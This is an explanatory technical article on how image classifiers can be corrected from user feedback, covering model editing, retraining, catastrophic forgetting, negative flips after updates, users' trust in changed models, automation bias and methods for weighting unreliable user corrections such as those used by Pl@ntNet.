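In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how correcting single pictures changes real networks. They collected 2,354 photos from Flickr that one network tended to get wrong, such as volleyballs that it labelled as basketballs, and added 1,952 AI-generated pictures. They corrected one picture at a time, usually with up to 100 steps, and checked whether the network now got that picture right, whether it got similar pictures right, and whether its answers for unrelated pictures stayed the same.

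Most methods fixed the chosen picture almost every time. None fixed a high share of errors on similar pictures while changing little elsewhere, although Yang and colleagues' own method, which trains a small, selected set of weights, came closest. Training fewer weights changed fewer labels on unrelated pictures but also fixed fewer similar errors. The team deliberately chose unrelated pictures that the network was already unsure about, so a smaller share of labels would probably change in an ordinary photo library.

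A correction can cause more errors than it fixes. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) reports that fine-tuning on altered pictures of one class fixed errors in that class, but in other classes it typically caused more errors than it fixed.

An operator can reverse an update by restoring the old weights, provided they were saved and the model hasn't been updated since. If it has, restoring them also erases the later corrections. Subtracting only the unwanted change doesn't fully undo it, because each later update was calculated from weights that already included it.

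### Waiting for the next full retraining

With periodic retraining, the system stores the corrected Arctic fox photo with the others and uses it to train the next version. The training data still includes the old photos, so the new version is less likely to lose what the model learned from them. The old photos also dilute the correction's effect, since it would be one photo among many millions in the training data for a model like iNaturalist's.

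In *X-Edit*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a medical image classifier for ten passes on only the images it had got wrong, and separately retrained it on the whole dataset. They then compared the accuracy of the two versions on other images.

| Images | Method | Errors fixed | Change in test accuracy (points) | Seconds per image to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Fine-tuning | 14 of 14 | −0.94 | 1.71 |
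| Blood cells | Full retraining | 14 of 14 | −0.29 | 16.44 |
| Skin lesions | Fine-tuning | 93 of 93 | −4.04 | 0.35 |
| Skin lesions | Full retraining | 93 of 93 | −0.30 | 1.47 |
| Liver fibrosis | Fine-tuning | 8 of 8 | −56.74 | 0.56 |
| Liver fibrosis | Full retraining | 4 of 8 | −1.42 | 1.92 |

On the liver task, fine-tuning fixed all eight errors, but the classifier then got 80 fewer of the 141 test cases right. After full retraining it got only two fewer right, but half of the eight errors remained. The dataset is small and difficult, and fine-tuning made ten passes over only the errors, which is a much harsher update than one gradient step.

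The times in the table understate how long retraining would take for a single correction, because Liu and colleagues divided the total time by the number of images to correct. Retraining the skin classifier to correct 93 images took about 137 seconds in total, and correcting just one would have taken nearly as long. Retraining a large model such as iNaturalist's takes far longer.

Retraining can change the score of any picture, and the operator can't easily tell which changes came from the Arctic fox photo. The operator can test this directly by training the model again without that photo and comparing the two versions. Geirhos and colleagues point out that doing this for every picture in ImageNet would mean training 1.28 million models. To undo the correction, the operator can delete the photo from the stored data and retrain, or go back to the previous version and lose all the other corrections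 made since.

### Measuring recovery over many corrections

Users of a real system make many corrections. *OCRR* measures how quickly a classifier learns from a stream of corrections and how much it forgets. The test hides ten classes from the classifier at first, then sends it examples of them one at a time. Whenever the classifier gets one wrong, the test supplies the right label. After every 50 examples, the test measures accuracy separately on the new classes and the original ones.

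Both datasets contain text. Banking77 has questions from bank customers, and CLINC150 has requests on ten subjects. A version for images was still planned. The table gives the final results on Banking77 when the program corrected every error.

| System | New classes | Original classes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that keeps every entry | 88.7% | 95.4% |
| Memory with a random sample of 1,000 entries | 80.7% | 89.7% |
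| Memory with only the latest 100 entries | 98.8% | 1.4% |
| One gradient step on the last layer per correction | 54.4% | 92.8% |
| One gradient step on small added weights throughout a large network (LoRA) | 77.1% | 10.8% |

The memory that kept every entry reached 70% accuracy on the new classes after about 100 corrections, while the gradient step on the last layer never reached 70%. Adding an entry took about 10 microseconds, compared with 1 millisecond for a step on the last layer and 50 milliseconds for a step on the large network. When the program corrected only one error in ten, the memory still reached 65.5% accuracy on the new classes, while training the last layer reached 0%.

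The memory avoids part of the voting problem described above. It retrieves the five nearest entries but counts only those whose similarity is within 0.05 of the highest. A stored correction therefore decides the answer for a near-identical example, unless other entries are almost as close.

The test gives memories some advantages. *OCRR* introduces the test and the memory system that does best on it, and it corrects the large network with single steps, without the usual remedies for forgetting. That network was also weak to begin with, at 67.5% accuracy on the original classes. All the corrections were accurate, whereas users' corrections are often wrong. The stream also contains only new classes, but the Arctic fox belongs to a class the app already has. On images, the results from Samsung and from Kaymak and colleagues also favour memories, but neither team tested its system on corrections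 from real users.

The results for limited memories matter for phones, which eventually have to delete stored entries. Keeping only the latest 100 entries erased nearly everything about the original classes, while a random sample of 100 kept 50.9% accuracy on them. Dropping the least recently used prototype, as the Samsung paper suggests, should protect dishes the user eats often, but it could delete the only prototypes of a dish the user photographs once a year.

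### Corrections stored beside other fixed models

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) also stored corrections outside a fixed model, though they worked with language models rather than image classifiers. In *Learning on the Job*, they gave each model a memory of short written rules, which the model drew up from feedback after each task. They tested this on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with four attempts at each. One model's success rate was 2.6 times its rate without the memory when it received corrections after failed attempts, and 1.6 times when it learned only whether it had succeeded. Some of this gain came from repeating the same tasks, so the results don't show how well the rules would carry over to different ones.

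*Jev-DLC* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusts a fixed model's scores using a record of at most 324 bytes per user. The system stores no past examples. When a user replaces one choice with another, it changes the record just enough to rank the preferred choice higher, up to a set limit. This raised average accuracy from 39.4% to 44.8% on a text task in which users' choices tended to recur. Clearing the record restores the original model exactly.

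## Why can fixing one mistake cause others?

Updating a network's weights, unlike storing a correction separately, can cause errors on images the classifier already gets right. In the worst case, the network loses much of what it had learned, which is called catastrophic forgetting. More often, average accuracy rises but a small share of correct answers become wrong. These new errors, called negative flips, barely affect the average, but the owner of the photos may well notice them.

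### How training on new pictures erases old skills

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They taught a small network sums involving 1 and then sums involving 2, and the network soon got the first set wrong. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) gives the usual explanation, that the weights that matter for the first task change to suit the second. Each training step depends only on the pictures in the current batch, so if the batch contains no foxes, a change that ruins the recognition of foxes adds nothing to the loss. A later batch with foxes would push the weights back if the training data mixed old and new pictures, but no such batch arrives when the data is all new.

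The last layer adds a problem of its own. In a classifier that picks one label per picture, the class scores compete:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The gradient for each score is again *p<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*, so training on a photo labelled "badger" raises the "badger" score and lowers the score of every other class. Suppose a wildlife app recognises dogs and foxes, and its operator adds badgers by training on badger photos alone. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that only the biases change, that all three classes start with equal scores on each badger photo, and that the learning rate is 0.1. The first photo raises the "badger" bias by 0.067 and lowers the other two by 0.033 each. After 35 photos, the "badger" bias has risen by 2 relative to the "dog" bias. Any dog photo whose "dog" score used to exceed its "badger" score by less than 2 now gets the wrong label,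 even though its embedding hasn't changed.

### Four ways to protect old skills

Replay mixes stored old pictures into the new training data. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) describes a version that draws old pictures evenly from all earlier classes and adds them to each batch of new ones. The replay ratio is the number of old pictures divided by the number of new ones. With 128 new badger pictures and a ratio of 1, a batch has 256 pictures. With a ratio of 0.25, it has 160, so training is faster, but the old dog and fox pictures have less influence on each step.

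Elastic weight consolidation needs no old pictures during the update. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

$$L(w)=L_{new}(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_i^{*})^2$$

Here *w<sub>i</sub>*\* is the weight's value in the old version, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The importance *F<sub>i</sub>* is large if small changes to that weight strongly affected the old version's predictions on the old data. With *λ* = 1, moving a weight 0.1 away from its old value adds a penalty of 0.05 if its importance is 10, but only 0.0005 if its importance is 0.1. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) describes the effect as slower learning in the weights most relevant to earlier tasks.

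Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) tested the method on handwritten digits in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, a replication with the same title as the original paper. For each new task, they shuffled the pixels in a different fixed order or rotated the digits. The penalty greatly reduced forgetting compared with ordinary training, but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. Every task used the same ten digits as labels, so these tests don't cover the badger problem. The penalty discourages changes to old weights but doesn't compare dogs with badgers, so it may not stop "badger" from outscoring "dog".

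Distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another. In an update, the operator runs a copy of the old version on the new training pictures, then trains the new version to match the old version's scores for the old classes while also learning the new labels. This doesn't need stored photos either, but it preserves the old version's behaviour only on the kinds of picture that appear in the new data.

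An operator can also freeze most of a pretrained network and train only the last layer or a small set of added weights. Updating only the last layer cannot damage the embeddings, because the rest of the network stays fixed, but it can still bias that layer. Training few weights does not by itself protect the classifier, as *OCRR*'s test of small added weights showed.

### Which remedy works best for the same cost?

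Published scores for these methods are hard to compare because one method may store photos while another stores a second network. *LibContinual* (2025) therefore measures in megabytes everything a method stores besides the main network. With about 100 MB of this storage, the method iCaRL reached 91.44% accuracy and the method WA reached 82.28%. Both replay old pictures and use distillation. WA rescales the last layer to reduce its bias towards new classes, whereas iCaRL classifies without the last layer, picking the class whose average embedding is nearest the picture's. That difference may explain part of the gap, though the methods also differ in other ways.

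The replay methods in the comparison improved as they stored more pictures. The number of pictures that fit in a given amount of storage depends on their size, and this matters for phones. Without compression, 100 MB holds about 33,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a common size in such tests, but only about 660 at 224 by 224.

Which method works best can depend on computing time. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) reports that when all methods had the same amount of computation, simple replay beat every other one, including distillation, more elaborate ways of choosing which pictures to replay, and corrections to the last layer. Distillation has to run the old network as well as the new one, which leaves fewer training steps for the same amount of computation.

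Distillation did better in a more recent experiment. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) found that, with equal training budgets, it did about as well as replay from a 15% buffer. But the experiment used linear probing, which freezes the network and fits a new last layer on its embeddings, so the scores didn't reflect any bias in the old last layer. Distillation may preserve good embeddings and still leave a classifier that answers "badger" too often.

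On this evidence, replay is the safest choice for an operator who can keep the old photos. Distillation makes more sense if storage limits or users' deletion requests rule out replay. Full retraining, which replays everything, generally avoids catastrophic forgetting but does not prevent negative flips.

### A more accurate version with new errors

Suppose an operator tests two versions of a classifier on the same 1,000 images, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. The new version fixes 50 errors but misclassifies 30 images that the old version got right.

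| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The negative flip rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that stay correct. Here it is 870/900, or 96.7%. Of the new version's 80 errors, 30, or 37.5%, are new to users, so the update is not as harmless as either figure makes it look. In a library of 20,000 similar photos, about 600 would lose a correct label.

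Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured how often this happens on ImageNet. When they replaced a small network, ResNet-18, with the larger DenseNet-161, the error rate fell from 30.2% to 22.9%. The update fixed errors on about 11.4% of the test pictures, but another 4.0% flipped from right to wrong. Chance accounts for some of these flips, since two training runs of the same network on the same data also make different errors. Flips occurred even between two networks that Yan and colleagues had fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, at a rate of 7.8% on iNaturalist photos.

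Noisy labels can concentrate the new errors in a few classes. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise single characters from 4,960 clean pictures. They retrained it on 24,800 pictures with simulated labelling mistakes that swapped "i" with "l" and "o" with "0" at a noise level of 25%. Average accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. Accuracy on the capital Z fell from 79% to 21%, although the researchers had not corrupted that letter's labels.

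Other software may depend on exactly those characters. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a fraud filter that searches receipts for "Nlke", a fake company name spelt with a lower-case L. They estimate that the chance of misreading at least one letter in the name rose from 55% to 86%.

It would help operators to know in advance which pictures will flip. Yan and colleagues found that flipped pictures tended to be ones on which a group of networks was uncertain, but uncertainty did not separate them clearly from the rest. In a simple credit-risk model, Srivastava and colleagues found some flips even where one of the versions had been very confident. For language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested measures such as confidence and the amount of change between versions, and found that none worked everywhere.

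### Training the new version to keep correct answers

Bansal and colleagues proposed an extra penalty in training whenever the new version does badly on a picture the old version got right. Yan and colleagues tested the same penalty on ImageNet and found that it helped little. They had more success with focal distillation, which makes the new version imitate the old one mainly where the old one was right:

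$$L=L_{label}+\lambda\sum_i\left[\alpha+\beta\,\mathbf{1}_i\right]\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s^{new}(x_i)-s^{old}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how much the two versions' scores differ on each training picture *x<sub>i</sub>*. **1**<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the old version was right about that picture and 0 if it was wrong. Yan and colleagues set *α* to 1 and *β* to 5, so a difference in scores counts six times as much on pictures the old version got right as on pictures it got wrong.

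The table shows the results of replacing one ResNet-18 with another trained on the same ImageNet pictures. The old version's error rate was 30.2% in every row except the last. In that row, the old and new versions were each a group of 16 networks, and the old group's error rate was 26.1%.

| Training of the new version | New error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.3% | 6.4% |
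| Extra penalty for new errors | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Average of 16 networks | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Imitating the old version only on the pictures it got right was less effective, with a flip rate of 5.3%. Yan and colleagues say this is because the new version has to see the old one's behaviour on all pictures to learn it. Raising *β* to 20 cancelled the benefit, increasing flips to 6.9% and errors to 33.6%. Averaging 16 networks gave the fewest flips, but an operator would have to run all 16 on every picture.

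Focal distillation seems much less useful when the new version should be far better than the old one. In another test, the old version was a ResNet-18 trained on half the data, and the new version was a larger network trained on all of it. Per 1,000 pictures, one form of focal distillation prevented about 12 negative flips but caused about 48 more errors overall. The simple penalty for new errors did better, with slightly fewer flips and errors than ordinary training.

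This may explain why Bansal and colleagues found that the simple penalty worked better than imitation in their tests, which used data on criminal reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk. Their old models had learned from only 200 examples and their new ones from 5,000, and a new model trained to imitate a weak one also copies its poor probability estimates.

Adding classes is harder still. When Yan and colleagues went from 500 ImageNet classes to 1,000, focal distillation reduced flips among the original classes only from 8.1% to 7.1%. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, attribute part of the problem to shrinking margins. A picture's margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others:

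$$\gamma=s_y-\max_{j\ne y}s_j$$

If "coyote" joins "dog" and "fox" as a class, a dog photo that was far from any boundary may end up close to the new one. Ricci and colleagues counter this by adding a constant *k* to every new class's score during training. With *k* = 1.5, their setting for ImageNet, a dog photo has to score 1.5 points higher for "dog" than for "coyote" to tie. They remove the constant when training ends, which leaves the old classes with some margin. Because this handicaps the new classes, they also distil from two networks, the old version and one trained normally on all the classes.

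When the number of ImageNet classes grew from 500 to 1,000, ordinary training gave a flip rate of 9.2%. The better form of focal distillation reduced it to 7.6%, as did ELODI, an earlier method that distils from eight new networks and the old one. Ricci and colleagues' method reduced it to 6.1%, with a total error rate of 32.8% against 32.9% for ordinary training. To use it, the operator has to train an extra network and find a suitable *k*, which was 4 on the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset.

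They also tested updates to the last layer alone, using a large pretrained network on CIFAR-100. After ordinary training on the expanded set of classes, the error rate on the old classes rose from 13.3% to 19.4%, and 7.1% of the test pictures from those classes flipped from right to wrong. With the new method, the flip rate was 3.3%. The embeddings had not changed, so all of these flips came from the last layer. Some increase in errors is hard to avoid, because each picture has twice as many possible labels.

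Another approach is to keep both the old and new versions running and, for each picture, choose between their answers or combine them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists several such systems. They keep the old version's knowledge available, but they take more computing power to run and still need a way to decide which version to trust.

An update can also create a security problem that counting flips on ordinary pictures may not reveal. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates that reduce robustness. The new version may label a photo correctly but mislabel a slightly manipulated copy that the old version labeled correctly.

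### Why a better model can make its users do worse

People who regularly use a classifier learn when to trust it. A birdwatcher may accept its answers for ducks and double-check those for gulls. If an update improves the answers for gulls but introduces errors for ducks, the birdwatcher's habits no longer match where the classifier is reliable, even if it makes fewer errors overall.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with paid online workers and a simulated assistant called Marvin. Over 150 rounds, the workers decided whether objects of different shapes, colours and sizes were defective. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. A worker could also choose "compute", which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The researchers assigned the correct answers at random, so the workers could not learn to spot defects themselves. They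 could only learn when Marvin was wrong, such as on blue squares.

After 75 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, Marvin now made only some of its old errors, for example failing on small blue squares instead of all blue squares, and the workers' scores improved. For another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. These workers scored lower than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

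The payments help to explain the result. A worker who always knew when Marvin was wrong could earn an average of 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents afterwards. That worker could therefore gain at most 15 cents from the better model over the remaining 75 rounds, but would lose 16 cents by accepting a single wrong answer. Bansal and colleagues chose a heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions. A wrong tag in a photo library does much less harm, so a more accurate update could easily be worth some relearning there. The experiment also stopped 75 rounds after the update, whereas a doctor or birdwatcher might use the new version for years.

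In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) studied updates using real face recognition models. They asked 252 people to identify portraits from the American Civil War by looking through search results from one of two Microsoft models, released in 2017 and 2021. Each person completed eight searches, and the software picked a model at random for each search without showing which one.

The newer model was much better on its own. It found 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the older one, and returned about 20 results per search instead of 378. People working with it recognised 62.6% of the matches in their results, up from 56.1%, and about 81% of their identifications were correct with either model. Mohanty and colleagues call this a minimal improvement in team performance, but their measure leaves out matches that the model never showed. Multiplying the share of matches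 each model found by the share people recognised suggests that people found roughly 48% of all matches with the new model, a substantial gain over 30% with the old one.

This result does not contradict Bansal and colleagues, because the models changed at random from one search to the next and participants had no time to learn the weaknesses of either. Participants also couldn't reliably tell when the model had changed. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where there had been one and in 62% of the cases where there hadn't. Still, they rated the new model as more accurate on average.

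Users may therefore be slow to adjust their trust after an unannounced update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and another study in which telling users about an update helped restore trust after failures. The trust people report does not always match how they act. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, found that an update that changed a model's explanations could alter people's trust and satisfaction but did not affect how often they followed the model's advice.

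A birdwatcher who is told that the model has changed still won't know to start checking its duck identifications. Bansal and colleagues point out that developers often cannot summarise a model's new errors in terms people can understand, and that frequent updates would mean retraining users often. Developers can instead protect the answers people already rely on. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty for new errors to individual users and got a better balance between compatibility and accuracy, though on data other than images.

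Operators can also let people keep the old version for a while. In a second study by Mohanty and colleagues, ten regular users of a site for identifying Civil War photos could switch between the two face recognition models for two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 of their 100 photos, the old one for 27, and both for 19. In one search, the new model did not show a face that the old model ranked second.

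## How far can users' corrections be trusted?

Most of the tests so far used accurate corrections. Real users make honest mistakes, and they ignore many pictures because they are busy. They also notice some kinds of error far more often than others, and tend to accept whatever label the model suggests. Asking several people about each picture helps correct honest mistakes, but it helps less if they have all seen the same wrong suggestion.

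### Honest mistakes

In *Crowdsourcing snake identification with online communities of professional herpetologists*, 250 professionals and keen amateurs tried to name the snakes in 963 photos. When they gave an answer, they got the species right about half the time. Voting helped a lot, since the most common answer was wrong for only 16% of the photos. But voting fails when people share a misconception. For one photo of a Mojave rattlesnake, 57 of the 79 people who answered gave the same wrong species, and only nine were right.

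Experts aren't always more accurate than non-experts. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2016) showed people pairs of bumblebee pictures from field guides and asked whether both bees belonged to the same species. Both groups were right less than 60% of the time. The experts answered more consistently when they saw the same pair again and were more cautious about committing to an answer.

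People also disagree about what to call things they recognise. In *How do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, Ayub, Mehta and colleagues had 40 students teach a robot the names of 25 household objects. The students used three different labels for an apple and 14 for a red cup. Ten of them gave the same label to at least two different objects, and one named a stapler "The Better Robot". Private names like this are harmless in a personal photo library but add noise to a model that many people share.

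### Mistakes that nobody corrects

In a study by Ayub and colleagues, only 18 of the 40 students who taught objects to a robot retaught one in the same session after the robot got it wrong. Half the students had a robot that trained only on the newest objects, and its accuracy fell from 52% in the first session to between 22% and 29% in later ones. The other robot stored averages for each object, and its accuracy stayed at about 54%. Even so, the study found no significant difference in how often students retaught the two robots. An operator therefore can't assume that users will correct a worse model more often.

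The corrections that do arrive are a biased sample of the errors, because people notice some kinds more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of the errors with a wrong digit and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules.

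These were tables, not photos, but species identification also involves both obvious and subtle errors. Suppose a classifier makes 100 obvious mistakes and 100 subtle ones, and users catch 82% of the obvious mistakes and 31% of the subtle ones. The operator receives 113 corrections, 73% of them for obvious mistakes. Retraining on these corrections gives the model less help with the subtle mistakes, which users often don't know enough to spot.

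Asking users for better feedback can also reduce how much they give. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to supply the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same. This is a problem for operators because replacement labels are the most useful kind of feedback. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

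### Accepting a wrong suggestion

*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people accept a classifier's wrong labels on bird photos. Sixty people without special training each judged whether the suggested species was right for 30 photos. One group also saw five example photos of the suggested species. The other group saw one example photo of each of the model's five top-ranked species.

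The researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong labels for the experiment, but the model was right on 88.6% of the full test set. The last column of the table shows what would happen if people accepted labels on the full test set at the same rates as in the experiment.

| Examples shown | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels accepted | Share of accepted labels that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
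| Suggested species only | 78% | 91% | 90.1% |
| Five most likely species | 51% | 80% | 92.4% |

If the operator assumed that the model was always right, 88.6% of the labels would be correct. Having the first group confirm the labels would raise this by only 1.5 points, because that group accepted wrong labels almost as readily as right ones. Seeing rival species made people more suspicious, so the labels they accepted were more often correct, but they also rejected more correct labels.

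Someone who can't tell two terns apart may accept a wrong label out of ignorance rather than deference, and the experiment couldn't separate the two because it had no group that named the birds without a suggestion. A better design has the same people judge the same images with and without the model's help. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did this with nine readers and 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

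The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which experience gave less protection against wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how many of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have misread on their own.

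People who can easily check a suggestion are harder to mislead. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), people with medical expertise labelled clinical notes, and the median user accepted 17% of the wrong labels suggested to them. Even so, ten users accepted "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, as a label for a patient's persistent cough. Users who received suggestions also added fewer labels of their own.

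In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling video kept only 24.2% of the model's suggested segments unchanged, but they deleted none. They may have revised the segments without asking whether they should be there at all.

If users accept wrong labels and the operator trains on them, the next version of the model may learn the same mistakes. One remedy is to hide the model's suggestion. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people whether wildlife camera photos contained an animal. The model was unsure about all 80 photos and would have passed them to a human. Some photos came with the model's prediction, some with a note that the model had deferred to a human, some with both and some with neither. People were more accurate when they knew that the model had deferred but didn't know its prediction.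 Hiding suggestions takes users more time, so an operator might do it only for a small sample of pictures.

### Telling busy users from satisfied ones

If a user leaves a label unchanged, the operator has to guess whether the user agreed with it or never looked. *SURF* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020), a study from the bank J.P. Morgan, proposed an algorithm that estimates how often each user is too busy to respond.

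SURF extends a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Their method estimates how often each user gives each label to pictures of each true class. It starts with a guess at the correct labels and uses that guess to estimate these rates. It then uses the rates to improve the guess, giving more influence to reliable users, and repeats both steps until the labels settle. If silence counts as agreement, however, users who are too busy to respond end up confirming the classifier's errors.

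SURF adds a busyness rate *ε* for each user. It chooses the rate that makes the user's behaviour across all their pictures most likely, where each picture contributes the following:

$$L(\varepsilon)=\begin{cases}\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\,p & \text{if the classifier's label stays}\\(1-\varepsilon)(1-p) & \text{if the user changes it}\end{cases}$$

Here *p* is the current estimate of the probability that the classifier's label is right. Suppose other users' answers suggest that the classifier has a 20% chance of being right on each of ten pictures. An attentive user would leave about two of those labels alone. If a user leaves six alone, the best estimate of *ε* is 0.5, the solution to *ε* + 0.2(1 − *ε*) = 0.6. SURF then treats the labels this user leaves alone as weak evidence, but gives full weight to any label they change.

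Lockhart and colleagues tested this with simulated users. They took the correct labels of 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and simulated a classifier and 15 users that mislabeled the digits at set rates. They did not use the images or retrain a classifier. In one test, the classifier and the users were each wrong 25% of the time, users were busy 30% of the time, and five users saw each digit. Majority vote recovered 88.0% of the correct labels, Dawid and Skene's method 92.0%, and SURF 98.5%. When the classifier was wrong 75% of the time and users half the time, majority vote recovered 47.6% and SURF 96.8%.

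Such high scores are possible because each simulated user mixed up digits in a fixed pattern, which the algorithm could learn. Real users are less predictable. SURF also failed badly in some settings. When all 15 users saw every digit, always responded and were wrong 75% of the time, SURF recovered only 57.6% of the correct labels, fewer than the 75% that the classifier got right on its own. Dawid and Skene's original method recovered all the correct labels in the same setting.

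SURF also needs several people to see each picture, so that their answers can show when the classifier is probably wrong. That may work for a shared collection, but a private photo library usually has only one owner.

### Trusting users who agree with the classifier

*Some people aren't worth listening to* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study from the same team, dealt with the case where each item gets feedback from only one person. A text classifier learned from a pool of five simulated users. Reliable users always gave the right label, noisy users picked one at random, and confused users consistently mistook some categories for others. The data were emails from four newsgroups and Reuters articles in ten categories.

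The system gave each user a trust score:

$$T=\frac{\text{times the user and the classifier agreed}}{\text{labels the user gave}}$$

It then trained only on feedback from users whose score was above a threshold, or above the group's average. Suppose there are four categories and the classifier is right 60% of the time. A reliable user agrees with it 60% of the time, and a user who picks at random agrees 25% of the time, so a threshold of 0.3 separates them.

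The team split the data into ten parts and retrained the classifier as each part arrived, averaging the results over 100 runs. One noisy user among five did little harm, even without filtering. When four of the five were noisy, filtering clearly helped on the Reuters articles but hardly at all on the newsgroups. One confused user did much more damage than one noisy user, because the classifier learns a false rule from consistent errors, while random errors partly cancel out. On the Reuters articles, filtering out the confused user worked as well as knowing in advance who was reliable.

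The trust score has an obvious weakness because it rates users by how well they agree with the classifier. In some runs, the classifier made mistakes early on, so reliable users disagreed with it and their scores fell below the average. The system then ignored feedback from the people who could have corrected it, sometimes for the rest of the run. Occasionally it did worse than a system that accepted all feedback. To avoid this, Lockhart and colleagues had the system in the tests with noisy users accept all feedback for the first three stages.

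Users who defer to the classifier would make the problem worse. A user who accepted every suggestion would have a trust score of 100%, compared with 60% for the reliable user in the example. The simulation did not show this effect because its users never saw the classifier's labels before answering.

### How Pl@ntNet weighs its users

Pl@ntNet, a plant identification app, scores users against other people instead of against its model. The app suggests species for a user's photos, and the user confirms one or enters another. Other users can then vote on the identification. Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, explain how the app turns these votes into training labels. They tested it on 6.7 million observations of plants from south-western Europe, with about 9 million votes from 823,251 users. (An observation is one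 or more photos of the same plant.)

Dawid and Skene's method would be impractical here. With 11,425 species, each user's table would have about 130 million entries. Pl@ntNet instead gives each user a single weight, based on how many species they have identified correctly. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Every user starts with a weight of about 0.74.
2. For each observation, the algorithm adds up the weights behind each proposed species and picks the one with the highest total.
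3. It marks the observation as valid for training if that total is at least 2 and makes up at least 70% of all the weight on the observation.
4. It counts the species each user has identified correctly. A species counts in full if the user named it on their own observation and that observation is valid. It counts as a tenth if the user only voted for it on other people's observations and agreed with the winning label. The algorithm rounds the total to a whole number, *n*.
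5. It calculates new weights and repeats steps 2 to 5 until the results stop changing.

The weight formula is:

$$w=n^{0.5}-n^{0.2}+0.74$$

| Species identified (*n*) | Weight | Can validate a label alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.74 | No |
| 2 | 1.01 | No |
| 7 | 1.91 | No |
| 8 | 2.05 | Yes |
| 100 | 8.23 | Yes |

For a user who has identified eight species, the weight is 2.83 − 1.52 + 0.74 = 2.05. For seven species, the weight is 2.65 − 1.48 + 0.74 = 1.91. A user with eight species can therefore make an observation valid alone, while a user with seven needs support from others. Three new users who agree can also make an observation valid, because their combined weight is 2.23.

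Suppose a user with eight species labels a photo "common poppy". If one new user disagrees, the label has 73% of the weight and the observation stays valid. If two disagree, the label's share falls to 58%, and the observation becomes invalid and drops out of the training data. If three disagree and all name the same other species, that species becomes the label, but the observation remains invalid because the new label has only 52% of the weight. Against a user with 100 species, it takes five new users to make the observation invalid and 12 to change the label.

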